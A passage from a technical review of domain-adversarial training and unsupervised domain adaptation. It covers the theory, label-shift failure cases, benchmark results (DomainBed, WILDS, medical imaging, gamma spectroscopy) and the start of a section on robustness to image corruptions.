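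The comparison also shows what the feature extractor would minimise if the domain classifier were perfect. Let $p_S$ and $p_T$ be the distributions of source and target features. By the formula for the best discriminator in *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), the best domain classifier gives features $z$ a probability of $p_S(z)/(p_S(z)+p_T(z))$ of coming from the source. Substituting this into the domain loss gives

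$$L_d=2\log2-2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_S,p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and $\log2$ for distributions that do not overlap. Raising the domain loss therefore brings the two feature distributions closer together. In this ideal case, domain-adversarial training amounts to ERM on the source domain with a penalty of $2\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_S,p_T)$.

Real training only approximates this. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that the convergence proof for generative adversarial networks assumes that training updates both players' functions directly, whereas in practice it updates only the networks' weights. Ganin and colleagues' statement that their procedure converges to a saddle point is therefore too strong.

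Another problem arises when the domains are easy to tell apart. If the domain classifier gives the correct domain a probability of 0.99, the gradient of its loss with respect to its raw score has size 0.01, so reversing it gives the feature extractor very little to learn from. Generative networks often avoid this by training the generator on swapped labels. The equivalent here is to train the features to make the domain classifier give the wrong answer, which produces a gradient of size 0.99. Ganin and Lempitsky tried this and found no significant improvement.

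### Choosing settings without target labels

Developers normally choose settings such as $\lambda$ by testing on labelled data like those the model will meet, but in domain adaptation the target data have no labels. For their smaller experiments, Ganin and colleagues use reverse validation:

1. Set aside a tenth of the source data and a tenth of the target data.
2. Train a classifier on the remaining labelled source data and unlabelled target data.
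3. Use it to label the target data.
4. Train a second classifier in the opposite direction, with these predicted labels as the labelled data and the source inputs as the unlabelled data.
5. Measure the second classifier's error on the source examples set aside at the start, whose true labels are known.

The settings with the lowest error are chosen. If the first classifier labels the target data almost at random, the second learns little from those labels and does badly. But this method can miss mistakes that cancel out. Suppose the first classifier matches source cats with target dogs and source dogs with target cats. It gets every target label wrong, but if the second classifier matches the domains in the same way, it reverses the swap and gets the source labels right. This is a real risk because Ganin and colleagues start the second classifier from the first one's weights, which they found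 improved accuracy.

For large image networks, they thought a search over settings would take too much computation and used the fixed schedule for $\lambda$. Ganin and Lempitsky also suggest monitoring the source error and the domain classifier's error. In their experiments, adaptation tended to work better when the source error was low and the domain classifier's error was high. Both conditions would also hold in the example with swapped cats and dogs, so this check would not detect that failure.

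### Results on images and reviews

Ganin and colleagues compared their method with a network trained only on source data and with one trained on labelled target data, which they treat as an upper limit. The last column shows how much of the gap between those two networks the method closed.

| Source and target | Source only | Domain-adversarial | Trained on target | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
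| MNIST digits to MNIST-M (digits blended with photographs) | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% | 56% |
| Synthetic to real house numbers (SVHN) | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% | 80% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% | 43% |
| Synthetic to real road signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% | 46% |

(The paper prints 52.9% as the share for the first pair, but its own accuracies give 55.8%.)

The gains are substantial, but their size is uncertain. Ganin and Lempitsky reported different accuracies for the same four pairs in an earlier paper. From SVHN to MNIST, the gain was 12 points in the earlier paper and 19 in the later one. On road signs, it fell from 15 points to 10, mostly because the source-only network's accuracy rose from 74.0% to 79.0%.

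Access to target images probably made a large difference on MNIST-M. Volpi and colleagues' fictitious examples, computed without target data, raised accuracy there by less than 4 points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different networks and amounts of training data.

The synthetic house numbers show how much a good simulation can do before any adaptation. Ganin and colleagues generated about 500,000 images from computer fonts, choosing by hand how much to vary the position, rotation, colours and blur to resemble SVHN. The largest remaining difference was the clutter behind real house numbers. A network trained only on the synthetic images came within 6 percentage points of the accuracy of one trained on real house numbers. Adding the domain classifier closed most of that gap, without anybody having to identify how the two sets of images differed.

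The method failed to adapt a network from MNIST to SVHN, where accuracy stayed at about 25%, the same as without adaptation. Ganin and colleagues found that a network trained on MNIST produced very different features for the two domains, while a network trained on SVHN produced features that overlapped much more. The method may need the features to overlap somewhat before adaptation starts.

Domain-adversarial training raised accuracy on photographs of office objects from 64.2% to 73.0% with Amazon product pictures as the source and webcam pictures as the target. Between webcam pictures and pictures from a better camera, the source-only network already had at least 96% accuracy, and the gains in the two directions were 0.3 and 1.4 points.

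The gains on Amazon reviews were much smaller. The task was to predict whether a review was positive, with one type of product as the source and another as the target. Averaged over the 12 source-target pairs, accuracy was 76.3% with the domain classifier and 76.1% without it. Ganin and colleagues put the probability that their method was better at 0.87, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

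They then replaced the raw word counts with features that a denoising autoencoder learned from randomly corrupted reviews in both domains. This raised average accuracy to 80.3% without the domain classifier and 81.3% with it, so random noise helped about four times as much as the domain classifier. The denoising features improved accuracy despite having a higher estimated divergence than the raw data, so a lower divergence is not necessary for a lower target error. The random combinations of word features show that it is not sufficient either.

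### When the second domain is an altered copy of the first

Domain-adversarial training is strictly a form of training on synthesised perturbations when the second domain consists of altered copies of the first. The domain classifier then learns to detect the alteration, and the feature extractor learns to remove traces of it from the features.

With altered copies, the class proportions are the same in both domains, and each copy has the label of its original, so the developer can also train the label predictor on the copies, as in ordinary augmentation. But the domain classifier can only remove information about the alteration that the developer chose. If the real shift is different, there is no reason to expect the features to ignore it.

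Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, use adversarial examples as the second domain. Their method, DIAL, computes a perturbation $\delta$ for each input with projected gradient descent and minimises

$$L_y(x)+\lambda L_{\text{rob}}(x+\delta)-r\big[L_d(x)+L_d(x+\delta)\big].$$

The first term is the label loss on clean inputs. The second is either the label loss on perturbed inputs or, much as in TRADES, a penalty on the difference between the clean and perturbed predictions. The last term trains the features to hide whether an input is perturbed, again through gradient reversal, and its weight $r$ grows during training.

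The second term is still necessary because the domain classifier compares only whole distributions. If perturbing a cat gave it the features of a dog and perturbing a dog gave it the features of a cat, the two distributions would match, but every perturbed prediction would be wrong. The second term penalises these swaps because it compares each perturbed input with its own label or its own clean prediction.

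Levi and colleagues justify the method with a bound similar to the one by Ben-David and colleagues. They treat the perturbed inputs as the target domain and have to assume that the perturbations don't change the true labels. They report that DIAL improves both clean and robust accuracy on four image benchmarks, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Ring artefacts in CT images

In computed tomography (CT), a detector that reads slightly too high or too low leaves a ring in the image. *Improving Artifact Robustness for CT Deep Learning Models Without Labeled Artifact Images* (Cheung, Savine and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unlabelled images with such rings can make a classifier robust to the rings. The classifier had to recognise 11 organs in small images.

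They simulated the rings by converting each image back into detector readings, changing every detector's readings by a random factor of up to 10%, and reconstructing the image. The conversion also leaves traces, which a domain classifier could have used instead of the rings. To avoid this, they reconstructed each image with and without the detector errors and added only the difference between the two reconstructions to the original image.

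All the classifiers were based on ResNet-50, a standard image network. The accuracies are averages over five training runs:

| Training data | Clean images | Images with rings |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images with labels | 100.0% | 38.7% |
| Clean, noisy and rotated images, all with labels | at least 99.9% | 48.6% |
| Clean images with labels, ring images without (domain-adversarial) | 94.4% | 77.4% |
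| Ring images with labels | 90.6% | 99.9% |

Training with unlabelled ring images doubled the accuracy on rings but lowered accuracy on clean images by about 6 points. Training on other distortions raised accuracy on rings by about 10 points, although the paper's abstract describes this as no improvement. Labelled ring images did far better than either. A developer who can simulate an artefact can also copy the labels from the clean images, so domain-adversarial training would be a poor choice then. The experiment is more relevant to a hospital whose scanner starts producing an artefact that nobody has simulated.

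That hospital should probably expect a smaller gain. In the experiment, every unlabelled ring image was a copy of a labelled clean one, so the two domains had the same anatomy and the same proportions of organs. Images from another scanner would also show different patients.

The design does not isolate the effect of the domain classifier either. ResNet-50 rescales its internal activations using averages over the training images, so including ring images in training could by itself have improved accuracy. A control run with $\lambda=0$ would have measured this effect.

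Validation accuracy depended heavily on the schedule for $\lambda$. It was 84.1% with the schedule of Ganin and colleagues, 68.6% with a constant $\lambda$, and 91.9% with a schedule that stayed low for most of training and rose steeply at the end. Schedules that started high and fell gave less than 60%. The paper does not say whether the validation images had rings. If they did, Cheung and colleagues chose the schedule using target labels, which would not be available in practice.

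The method did not help when the second domain was the same images rotated by 90 degrees. Accuracy on rotated images was 46.0%, compared with 46.7% for training on clean images alone. Cheung and colleagues attribute this to convolutional networks having no built-in mechanism for handling rotation. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the network trained on labelled clean, noisy and rotated images classified at least 99.9% of each kind correctly. A single network could therefore do well on both domains, so a low $\beta$ was achievable, but domain-adversarial training did not find such a network.

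### From adult to newborn brain scans

A 2026 study separates the effects of the altered copies and the domain classifier. Magnetic resonance (MR) scans are slow, but scanners can speed them up by taking only a quarter or an eighth of the usual measurements and having a network reconstruct the image. Most public data for training such networks come from adults. Newborn brains are smaller, their scans are noisier, and the contrast between white and grey matter is reversed.

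In *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization*, Moore, Leijser and colleagues (2026) made altered copies of adult scans that imitate this contrast. They grouped the pixels by brightness to approximate the tissues, swapped the brightness of white and grey matter, blurred the boundaries and converted the result back into scanner measurements. They trained the same network three ways: on the original adult scans, on the originals and the altered copies, and on both with an added domain classifier trained to distinguish originals from copies. Training used 50 adult scans and no newborn data, so this is domain generalisation. The test set contained 30 newborn scans from one hospital.

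Structural similarity (SSIM) is 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures pixel errors on a logarithmic scale, so a gain of 3 decibels (dB) means the mean squared error has halved.

| Test | Originals only | With altered copies | With copies and domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn, a quarter of measurements: SSIM | 0.866 | 0.895 | 0.924 |
| Newborn, a quarter: PSNR | 32.68 dB | 33.49 dB | 33.98 dB |
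| Newborn, an eighth: SSIM | 0.766 | 0.814 | 0.848 |
| Newborn, an eighth: PSNR | 26.26 dB | 29.56 dB | 29.43 dB |
| Adult, a quarter: PSNR | 38.03 dB | 38.37 dB | 35.29 dB |
| Adult, an eighth: PSNR | 34.11 dB | 34.28 dB | 33.05 dB |

With a quarter of the measurements, the copies and the domain classifier each raised the SSIM on newborn scans by 0.029. With an eighth, the copies added 0.048 and the domain classifier 0.034. The domain classifier did less well on PSNR. With an eighth of the measurements, the copies raised PSNR by 3.30 dB, and the domain classifier then lowered it by 0.13 dB. Its clearest benefit was on SSIM, which the networks were trained to maximise.

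The domain classifier also made adult reconstructions worse. With a quarter of the measurements, it lowered the PSNR on adult scans by 3.08 dB, which roughly doubles the mean squared error. This loss is more than twice the total gain on newborn scans with the same fraction of measurements, though Moore and colleagues call it slight. They suggest that the domain classifier removed information specific to ordinary adult scans that helps to reconstruct them.

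One of the paper's authors, a specialist in newborn medicine, also judged the newborn images. With a quarter of the measurements, all three networks produced images good enough for clinical use. The network with the domain classifier was the best. The one trained on originals alone came second, ahead of the one trained with altered copies, which contradicts both measures. With an eighth of the measurements, none of the networks produced images that were good enough.

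In plots of the internal features, newborn scans formed a separate cluster when the network was trained without the domain classifier. They overlapped much more with the adult scans when the classifier was used, even though it had not been trained on any newborn scans. Learning to ignore the artificial change in contrast may also have made the network less sensitive to the real one, but Moore and colleagues caution that such plots cannot establish the cause. They also did not compare their copies with generic ones, such as copies with random changes in contrast, so the study does not show that the copies had to resemble newborn scans.

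## Whether matching feature distributions is enough

The argument for domain-adversarial training is that if features have the same distribution in the source and target domains, and the same features have the same label in both, then a predictor has the same error rate in both. A low source error then implies a low target error.

Developers can measure the source error and estimate how closely the source and target features match. But they would need target labels to check whether the same features correspond to the same label in both domains, and the training objective doesn't ensure that they do.

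### Matched features with opposite labels

Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which the source error is zero and the source and target feature distributions match exactly, but every target prediction is wrong. Each input is a single number. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 below it. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above it. A single rule that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere would label both domains perfectly.

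Now suppose the feature extractor learns the map

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & \text{if } x\le 0,\\ x-1 & \text{if } x>0.\end{cases}$$

Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can do better than guess. But the source inputs with label 1 now lie above 1/2, while the target inputs with label 1 lie below it. Whatever a predictor $h$ answers for a feature $z$, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Writing $f_S$ and $f_T$ for the correct labels, its errors add up to

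$$R_S(h)+R_T(h)=\int_0^1\Big(\mathbf 1[h(z)\ne f_S(z)]+\mathbf 1[h(z)\ne f_T(z)]\Big)\,dz=1.$$

A predictor that outputs 1 above 0.6, for example, has a source error of 10% and a target error of 90%. Improving it on the source domain makes it worse on the target domain.

This is consistent with the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, in which the target error is at most the source error plus half the divergence plus $\beta$, the lowest total error that one predictor can reach across both domains. If the available predictors are intervals, $\beta$ is 0 before the mapping, but half the divergence is 1 because the domains do not overlap. The mapping reduces the divergence to 0 but raises $\beta$ to 1, so for a predictor with no source error, the bound on the target error is 100% both before and after.

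A harmless map also exists. If the feature extractor sends target inputs to $2-x$ instead of $x-1$, they are again uniform between 0 and 1, but inputs with label 1 now lie above 1/2 in both domains, so a single threshold classifies every input correctly. The two maps have the same source error and the same domain loss, so the training objective does not favour the harmless one. Which map a network learns would depend on its architecture and starting weights. The example proves that the harmful solution exists, but does not show that training often finds it.

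### Two hospitals with different disease rates

Matching can fail even when no labels are swapped. Suppose that 5% of patients have a disease in the source hospital and 25% in the target hospital. If the features have the same distribution in both, any predictor that uses them diagnoses the disease equally often in both. A predictor that is always right in the source hospital therefore diagnoses 5% of patients in both. Of 1,000 target patients, 250 are ill but only 50 receive the diagnosis, so the predictor misses at least 200 of them, however much data it is trained on.

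A predictor that is less accurate in the source hospital could do better in the target hospital, but its two error rates must add up to at least 20%. If it diagnoses a share $p$ of patients in each hospital, its error is at least $|p-0.05|$ in the source hospital and $|p-0.25|$ in the target hospital.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound that also covers imperfect matching:

$$R_S+R_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2.$$

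Here $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, computed with base-2 logarithms so that it lies between 0 and 1. The first distance measures how much the label frequencies differ between the two domains, and the second measures how much the feature distributions differ. The bound holds when the first is at least as large as the second.

The proof goes from the true source labels to the predicted source labels, then to the predicted target labels and then to the true target labels. The distance between the true source and target labels is at most the sum of these three steps. The middle step is at most the distance between the source and target features, because the predictions depend only on the features. The first and last steps are at most the square roots of the source and target errors, respectively. Rearranging and squaring gives the bound.

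For the two hospitals with perfectly matched features, the bound gives a total error of at least 3%, much less than the 20% from direct counting. In the example with opposite labels, it gives a minimum of zero, because half the inputs have label 1 in each domain. The bound therefore shows that matching features conflicts with unequal label frequencies, but it can greatly understate the harm.

The conflict also affects training. A perfect predictor would classify 5% of source patients and 25% of target patients as ill. A domain classifier could then label every ill patient "target" and everyone else "source", reducing its error from 50% to 40%. Gradient reversal therefore pushes the feature extractor to remove information about the diagnosis itself.

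Zhao and colleagues applied domain-adversarial training to four pairs of digit datasets drawn from MNIST, USPS and SVHN, which differ in how often each digit appears. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. The bound would lead us to expect this decline, though swapped classes could produce a similar one.

### Matching each class separately

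One remedy is to match the features within each class and let the class frequencies differ. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, call the required condition generalised label shift:

$$p_S(z\mid y)=p_T(z\mid y)\quad\text{for every class } y.$$

Ordinary label shift requires the raw inputs within each class to have the same distribution in the source and target domains. Here only the learned features $z$ have to meet this condition. In the hospital example, the features would have the same distribution in both hospitals among ill patients, and likewise among healthy ones. The source and target errors then add up to at most twice the source error on the class where that error is highest.

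Under this condition, weighting each source example by $w_y=p_T(y)/p_S(y)$ gives the source features the same distribution as the target features. For the two hospitals, the weight is 5 for ill patients and 0.79 for healthy ones. Tachet des Combes and colleagues use these weights in the domain classifier's loss, so that a difference in disease rates no longer helps the classifier identify the domain.

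The target frequencies are unknown, but the classifier's mistakes make it possible to estimate them, as in the method of Lipton and colleagues for ordinary label shift. Suppose the classifier diagnoses the disease in 80% of ill source patients and 10% of healthy ones. If it diagnoses 27.5% of target patients, the disease rate $q$ there must satisfy

$$0.8q+0.1(1-q)=0.275,$$

which gives $q=25\%$. With more classes this becomes a system of linear equations, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues solve approximately after each pass through the data, with the constraint that no weight is negative.

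They tested the method on standard datasets and on unbalanced versions that kept only 30% of the source images from half of the classes. VisDA's source images are synthetic and its target images are photographs. Office-Home contains images of everyday objects in four styles.

| Task | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial | With estimated weights | With true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and USPS digits | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
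| VisDA | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| VisDA, unbalanced | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home, unbalanced | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

Making the classes unbalanced reduced the benefit of plain domain-adversarial training on VisDA from 13.5 points to 3.8, and the weights restored much of that benefit. On unbalanced digits, applying the true weights to the domain loss alone raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, so most of the gain came from correcting the comparison between domains. This is better evidence than the earlier digit curves that unequal class frequencies cause the harm, because here the frequencies were changed deliberately.

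Each score is the best test accuracy reached at any point in training. Finding that point requires target labels, so the absolute accuracies are higher than one could expect to get without them. Tachet des Combes and colleagues chose this measure to be fair to plain domain-adversarial training, whose accuracy declines as training continues, so the advantage of the weights could be larger at the end of training.

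The conditional domain-adversarial network gives the domain classifier the predicted class probabilities combined with the features. The classifier can then compare the domains roughly class by class, but it relies on predictions because the true target labels are missing. The network reached 88.2% accuracy on the unbalanced digits, and adding estimated weights raised this to 93.2%.

Weighting does not solve the opposite-label problem. In that example, both classes are equally common in both domains, so every weight is 1 and the method reduces to plain domain-adversarial training. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching the weighted distributions is enough if the features form separate clusters, each containing the same class in both domains. Without target labels, a developer cannot check that the classes match.

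### A critique of these repairs

Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that no feature map is sufficient on its own when class frequencies differ. If the features of ill patients have the same distribution in both hospitals, and so do those of healthy patients, the overall distributions must differ because they mix the two groups in different proportions, unless the features no longer distinguish the groups. Methods that try to match both the overall distributions and those of each class therefore have contradictory aims.

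Matching the feature distribution of each class can still leave the predictor biased if the classes overlap, because the best prediction for the same features can depend on how common each class is. In the earlier pneumonia example, a cough was much stronger evidence of the disease during an outbreak, when the disease rate was higher.

Luo and Ren recommend combining class-by-class matching with weights, so their critique supports the approach of Tachet des Combes and colleagues. They prove that if the classes match exactly and the weights are correct, the weighted source error equals the target error for any predictor. But training can only approximate both conditions, and confirming that they hold would again require target labels.

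### DomainBed and the choice of settings

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods for domain generalisation on seven image datasets, using a testbed called DomainBed. The models were trained on several labelled source domains. In domain-adversarial training, a classifier was trained to tell these domains apart and the features were trained to make it fail, in the hope that features common to all the source domains would also suit a new one.

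Earlier papers had used different networks and augmentations, and some did not explain how the settings were chosen, so the researchers might have used test results to choose them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for domain generalisation is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because any such rule depends on an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains.

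They compared three rules for choosing a method's settings. Validating on images from the training domains assumes that the test domain is similar to them. Leaving out one training domain at a time and validating on it assumes that the test domain differs from the training domains about as much as they differ from one another. An "oracle" rule validates on labelled images from the test domain, which would not be available in practice. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

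| How the settings were chosen | ERM, PACS | Domain-adversarial, PACS | ERM, seven datasets | Domain-adversarial, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the training domains | 85.7% | 84.6% | 67.0% | 66.4% |
| One training domain left out | 83.3% | 84.0% | 63.8% | 61.2% |
| Images from the test domain (oracle) | 87.1% | 85.4% | 68.9% | 68.2% |

On PACS, the choice of tuning rule changed ERM's accuracy by up to 3.8 points, more than the difference between the two methods under any one rule. Tuning by leaving one domain out reversed which method scored higher. If a new method were tuned with the oracle and ERM with training-domain images, the reported improvement could come entirely from the difference in tuning.

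The differences on PACS are also close to the experimental uncertainty. With training-domain validation, the standard errors were 0.5 points for ERM and 1.1 for domain-adversarial training. In the same testbed, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) lists 85.5% for ERM and 83.7% for domain-adversarial training on PACS, but average accuracies of 68.9% and 68.7% over four datasets. The DomainBed results provide no evidence that domain-adversarial training generally helps in new domains, but they do not show that it generally does much harm. On one dataset, VLCS, domain-adversarial training beat ERM under all three rules.

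ERM also scored higher than every previously published method on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. They suspect that a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning explain this. The earlier papers often used smaller networks, so the comparison doesn't show that their methods had no effect.

Domain-adversarial training does worse here too when class frequencies are unequal. Yeom and colleagues list results for versions of five benchmarks in which a few classes dominate and the frequencies differ between domains. Domain-adversarial training scored 0.6 to 6.6 points below ERM on four of them and 1.2 points above it on the fifth, VLCS.

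Their own method instead uses a loss that moves each example's features towards the average features of the same class in other domains. It can use true labels because every source domain has them. On the standard version of VLCS, adding this loss to ERM raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6%. However, a class-by-class version of domain-adversarial training in DomainBed, which also used true labels, averaged 66.1% over the seven datasets, below ERM's 67.0%.

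### WILDS 2.0

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested whether unlabelled data help with natural shifts, such as a new hospital or country. They added unlabelled data to eight datasets and compared ERM with several methods that use such data. Each score is for the shifted test set, and the last column gives the best result from any method that uses unlabelled data, excluding domain-adversarial training.

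| Dataset and measure | ERM | Domain-adversarial | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumours in tissue from a new hospital (accuracy) | 82.0 | 68.4 | 91.4 |
| FMoW: land use in later satellite images (accuracy in the worst region) | 34.8 | 34.6 | 37.8 |
| iWildCam: animals in photographs from new camera traps (F1 score averaged over species) | 32.2 | 31.9 | 32.1 |
| PovertyMap: wealth in new countries (correlation, worse of urban and rural) | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
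| GlobalWheat: wheat heads in new fields (accuracy) | 50.5 | not tested | 49.3 |
| OGB-MolPCBA: activity of new kinds of molecule (average precision) | 28.3 | 20.4 | 27.5 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments (accuracy in the worst group) | 66.6 | not tested | 66.9 |
| Amazon: star ratings by new reviewers (accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers) | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.9 |

Domain-adversarial training did not beat ERM on any of the six datasets where Sagawa and colleagues tested it. It differed from ERM by less than one point on three datasets and did much worse on the tumour, wealth and molecule datasets. The size of the gap on tumours is uncertain because accuracy varied between runs, with standard deviations of 7 points for ERM and 9 for domain-adversarial training.

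A faulty implementation is an unlikely explanation, because the same code beat ERM on a common domain adaptation benchmark, with photographs as the source domain and sketches as the target. The researchers also chose the settings using labelled data from other shifted domains, so a lack of information for tuning does not explain the result either. The experiments do not show which premise failed on each dataset. On iWildCam, the unlabelled photographs came from extra cameras rather than the target ones, so matching them did not directly address the test shift.

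Unlabelled data gave clear gains only on Camelyon17 and FMoW, and only with Noisy Student and SwAV, which both rely heavily on augmentation. Noisy Student uses a trained model to label the unlabelled images, then trains a new model on those labels with strong augmentation. SwAV first learns features without labels by assigning differently augmented views of an image to the same cluster, then trains on the labelled source images.

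Augmentation alone also raised ERM's accuracy on Camelyon17, from 70.8% to 82.0%, probably because random colour changes imitate the different stains that hospitals use. Domain-adversarial training used the same augmentation as well as unlabelled slides from the target hospital, but scored 68.4%. Here, perturbing the images in a way that resembled the shift worked much better than matching features to the real target data.

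### Using the structure of the target data

Matching overall distributions ignores the groups that unlabelled target examples may form. In *Make the U in UDA Matter*, Yue, Zhang and Sun (2023) cluster the target examples without using the source labels. They then train a classifier to give similar predictions for two source examples of the same class or two target examples in the same cluster, and different predictions for other pairs. An additional penalty keeps either domain from dominating.

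This method scored higher than ERM on seven of the eight WILDS datasets and matched it on the molecule dataset. It reached 93.8% on Camelyon17 and 39.9% on FMoW, but gained only 0.5 points on Amazon reviews. On Camelyon17 it started from a network pretrained with SwAV, which reached 91.4% on its own, so most of the improvement over ERM came from the pretraining.

Yue and colleagues assume that the classes form separate clusters in the target domain, and that class is the only property that divides both the labelled source examples and the target clusters. If colour divides the target digits more clearly than shape does, their method can learn colour instead. It would also fail on the example with opposite labels, because the target inputs there are spread evenly and form no clusters.

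### Radioisotopes in simulated and measured spectra

Some applications benefit substantially from domain-adversarial training. In *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026) trained networks to identify radioactive isotopes from the energies of the gamma rays they emit. Labelled measurements are expensive, so the source data were 1.4 million simulated spectra of 32 isotopes. The target data were about 15,000 measurements from one type of handheld detector and about 10,000 from another, with the labels hidden during training.

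Averaged over five network architectures, domain-adversarial training raised accuracy from 76.7% to 91.4% on one detector and from 76.4% to 89.7% on the other. All five networks improved on both detectors. Another method, which reduces a statistical distance between the two sets of features without a domain classifier, also produced large gains.

The assumption that the same features should get the same label is plausible here, because an isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a good simulation reproduces them even if it gets the background or the detector's response slightly wrong. But Lalor and colleagues warn that matching features without using labels usually requires each isotope's spectra to differ little between domains.

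The gains may be somewhat overstated. The search for the best settings tried 100 combinations for each method, and labels were available for the target validation set. If the search used those labels, it had the same advantage as oracle selection in DomainBed.

In a third test, different software simulated each domain, and each spectrum could contain up to 14 isotopes. The score measured how well a network recovered the isotopes' proportions, with 1 being perfect. Domain-adversarial training raised the score by 0.03 to 0.06 for four of the five networks and lowered it slightly for the fifth. Training on labelled target data gave scores of about 0.89, roughly 0.2 higher than domain-adversarial training.

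Visible overlap in plots of the features is poor evidence that adaptation has worked, because the plots did not predict the gains. For one network in the all-simulated test, training visibly brought the domains together, but the score rose only from 0.65 to 0.69. With real measurements, the plots hardly changed, yet the same network's accuracy rose from 75% to 90%. Two-dimensional plots can distort distances between features, so matching may have improved without a visible change.

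### What pretrained networks change

Pretraining on large datasets can make a network robust to some shifts before any adaptation, which raises the baseline that domain-adversarial training has to beat. In WILDS 2.0, many of the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet photographs or from versions of BERT, a language model trained on general text. They still had a lot of room for improvement, as training with ERM on the additional images and their true labels raised the score from 32.2 to 44.0 on iWildCam and from 34.8 to 58.7 on FMoW.

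Further pretraining on unlabelled data closer to the task gave mixed results. Pretraining with SwAV raised ERM's score by 9.4 points on Camelyon17 and 1.5 on FMoW, but lowered it on iWildCam and PovertyMap. Pretraining the language models further on unlabelled comments and reviews did not help, possibly because BERT's original training text was already similar.

Yue and colleagues' method also did relatively poorly on PovertyMap and the molecule dataset, the two datasets that had no pretrained network available. They suggest that a network trained only on source data starts out biased towards the source domain, which makes it harder to find the right clusters.

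These networks are small by 2026 standards. A much larger pretrained model might already produce similar features for a class in both domains, which would make swapped classes less likely and leave smaller differences for domain-adversarial training to remove. But matching feature distributions would still conflict with unequal class frequencies, because the hospital calculation holds for any network.

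## Robustness to image corruptions absent from training

A network trained on one kind of image noise usually handles that noise well. In use, however, it may encounter blur, fog or heavy compression, and nobody can train on every possible corruption. Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether training on one perturbation protects against others. Much of the conflict came from differences in how strong the training noise was and how many clean images the network was also trained on. Beyond that, protection depends largely on whether the test corruption resembles something in the training data.

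### ImageNet-C

The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs:

- noise: Gaussian, shot (caused by the discrete nature of light) and impulse (scattered pixels with false colours)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
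- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five levels of severity. The corruptions do not depend on the classifier, so the benchmark measures average rather than worst-case performance.

Some corruptions make images much harder to classify than others. To adjust for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's error by that of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

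$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, measured an average accuracy under Gaussian noise of 11.4% for AlexNet and 29.3% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's corruption error is its error rate divided by AlexNet's, which is 70.7% / 88.6%, or 80%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions. Dividing by AlexNet's error rate gives more weight to easy corruptions. Lowering a model's error rate by one percentage point lowers its corruption error by 1.8 points for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise.

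ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, an improvement on AlexNet that came from ResNet-50's better accuracy on clean images. On a second measure, which counts only the increase in error over clean images, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions but allow other distortions, such as uniform noise. They supply four separate corruptions for choosing settings: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation. They also provide smaller versions of the benchmark, including CIFAR-10-C.

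### Specialists that fail on other noise

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. They compared the networks with people who saw each image for a fifth of a second. Networks trained on a single distortion consistently beat people on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, although the two kinds of noise look similar to people.

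Training on more kinds of distortion did not make networks robust to noise absent from training. Two networks were each trained on eight kinds of distortion, one without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise. They correctly classified only 11% to 14% of images with the missing noise. Guessing would give 6.25%, and a network trained on the missing noise scored above 70%.

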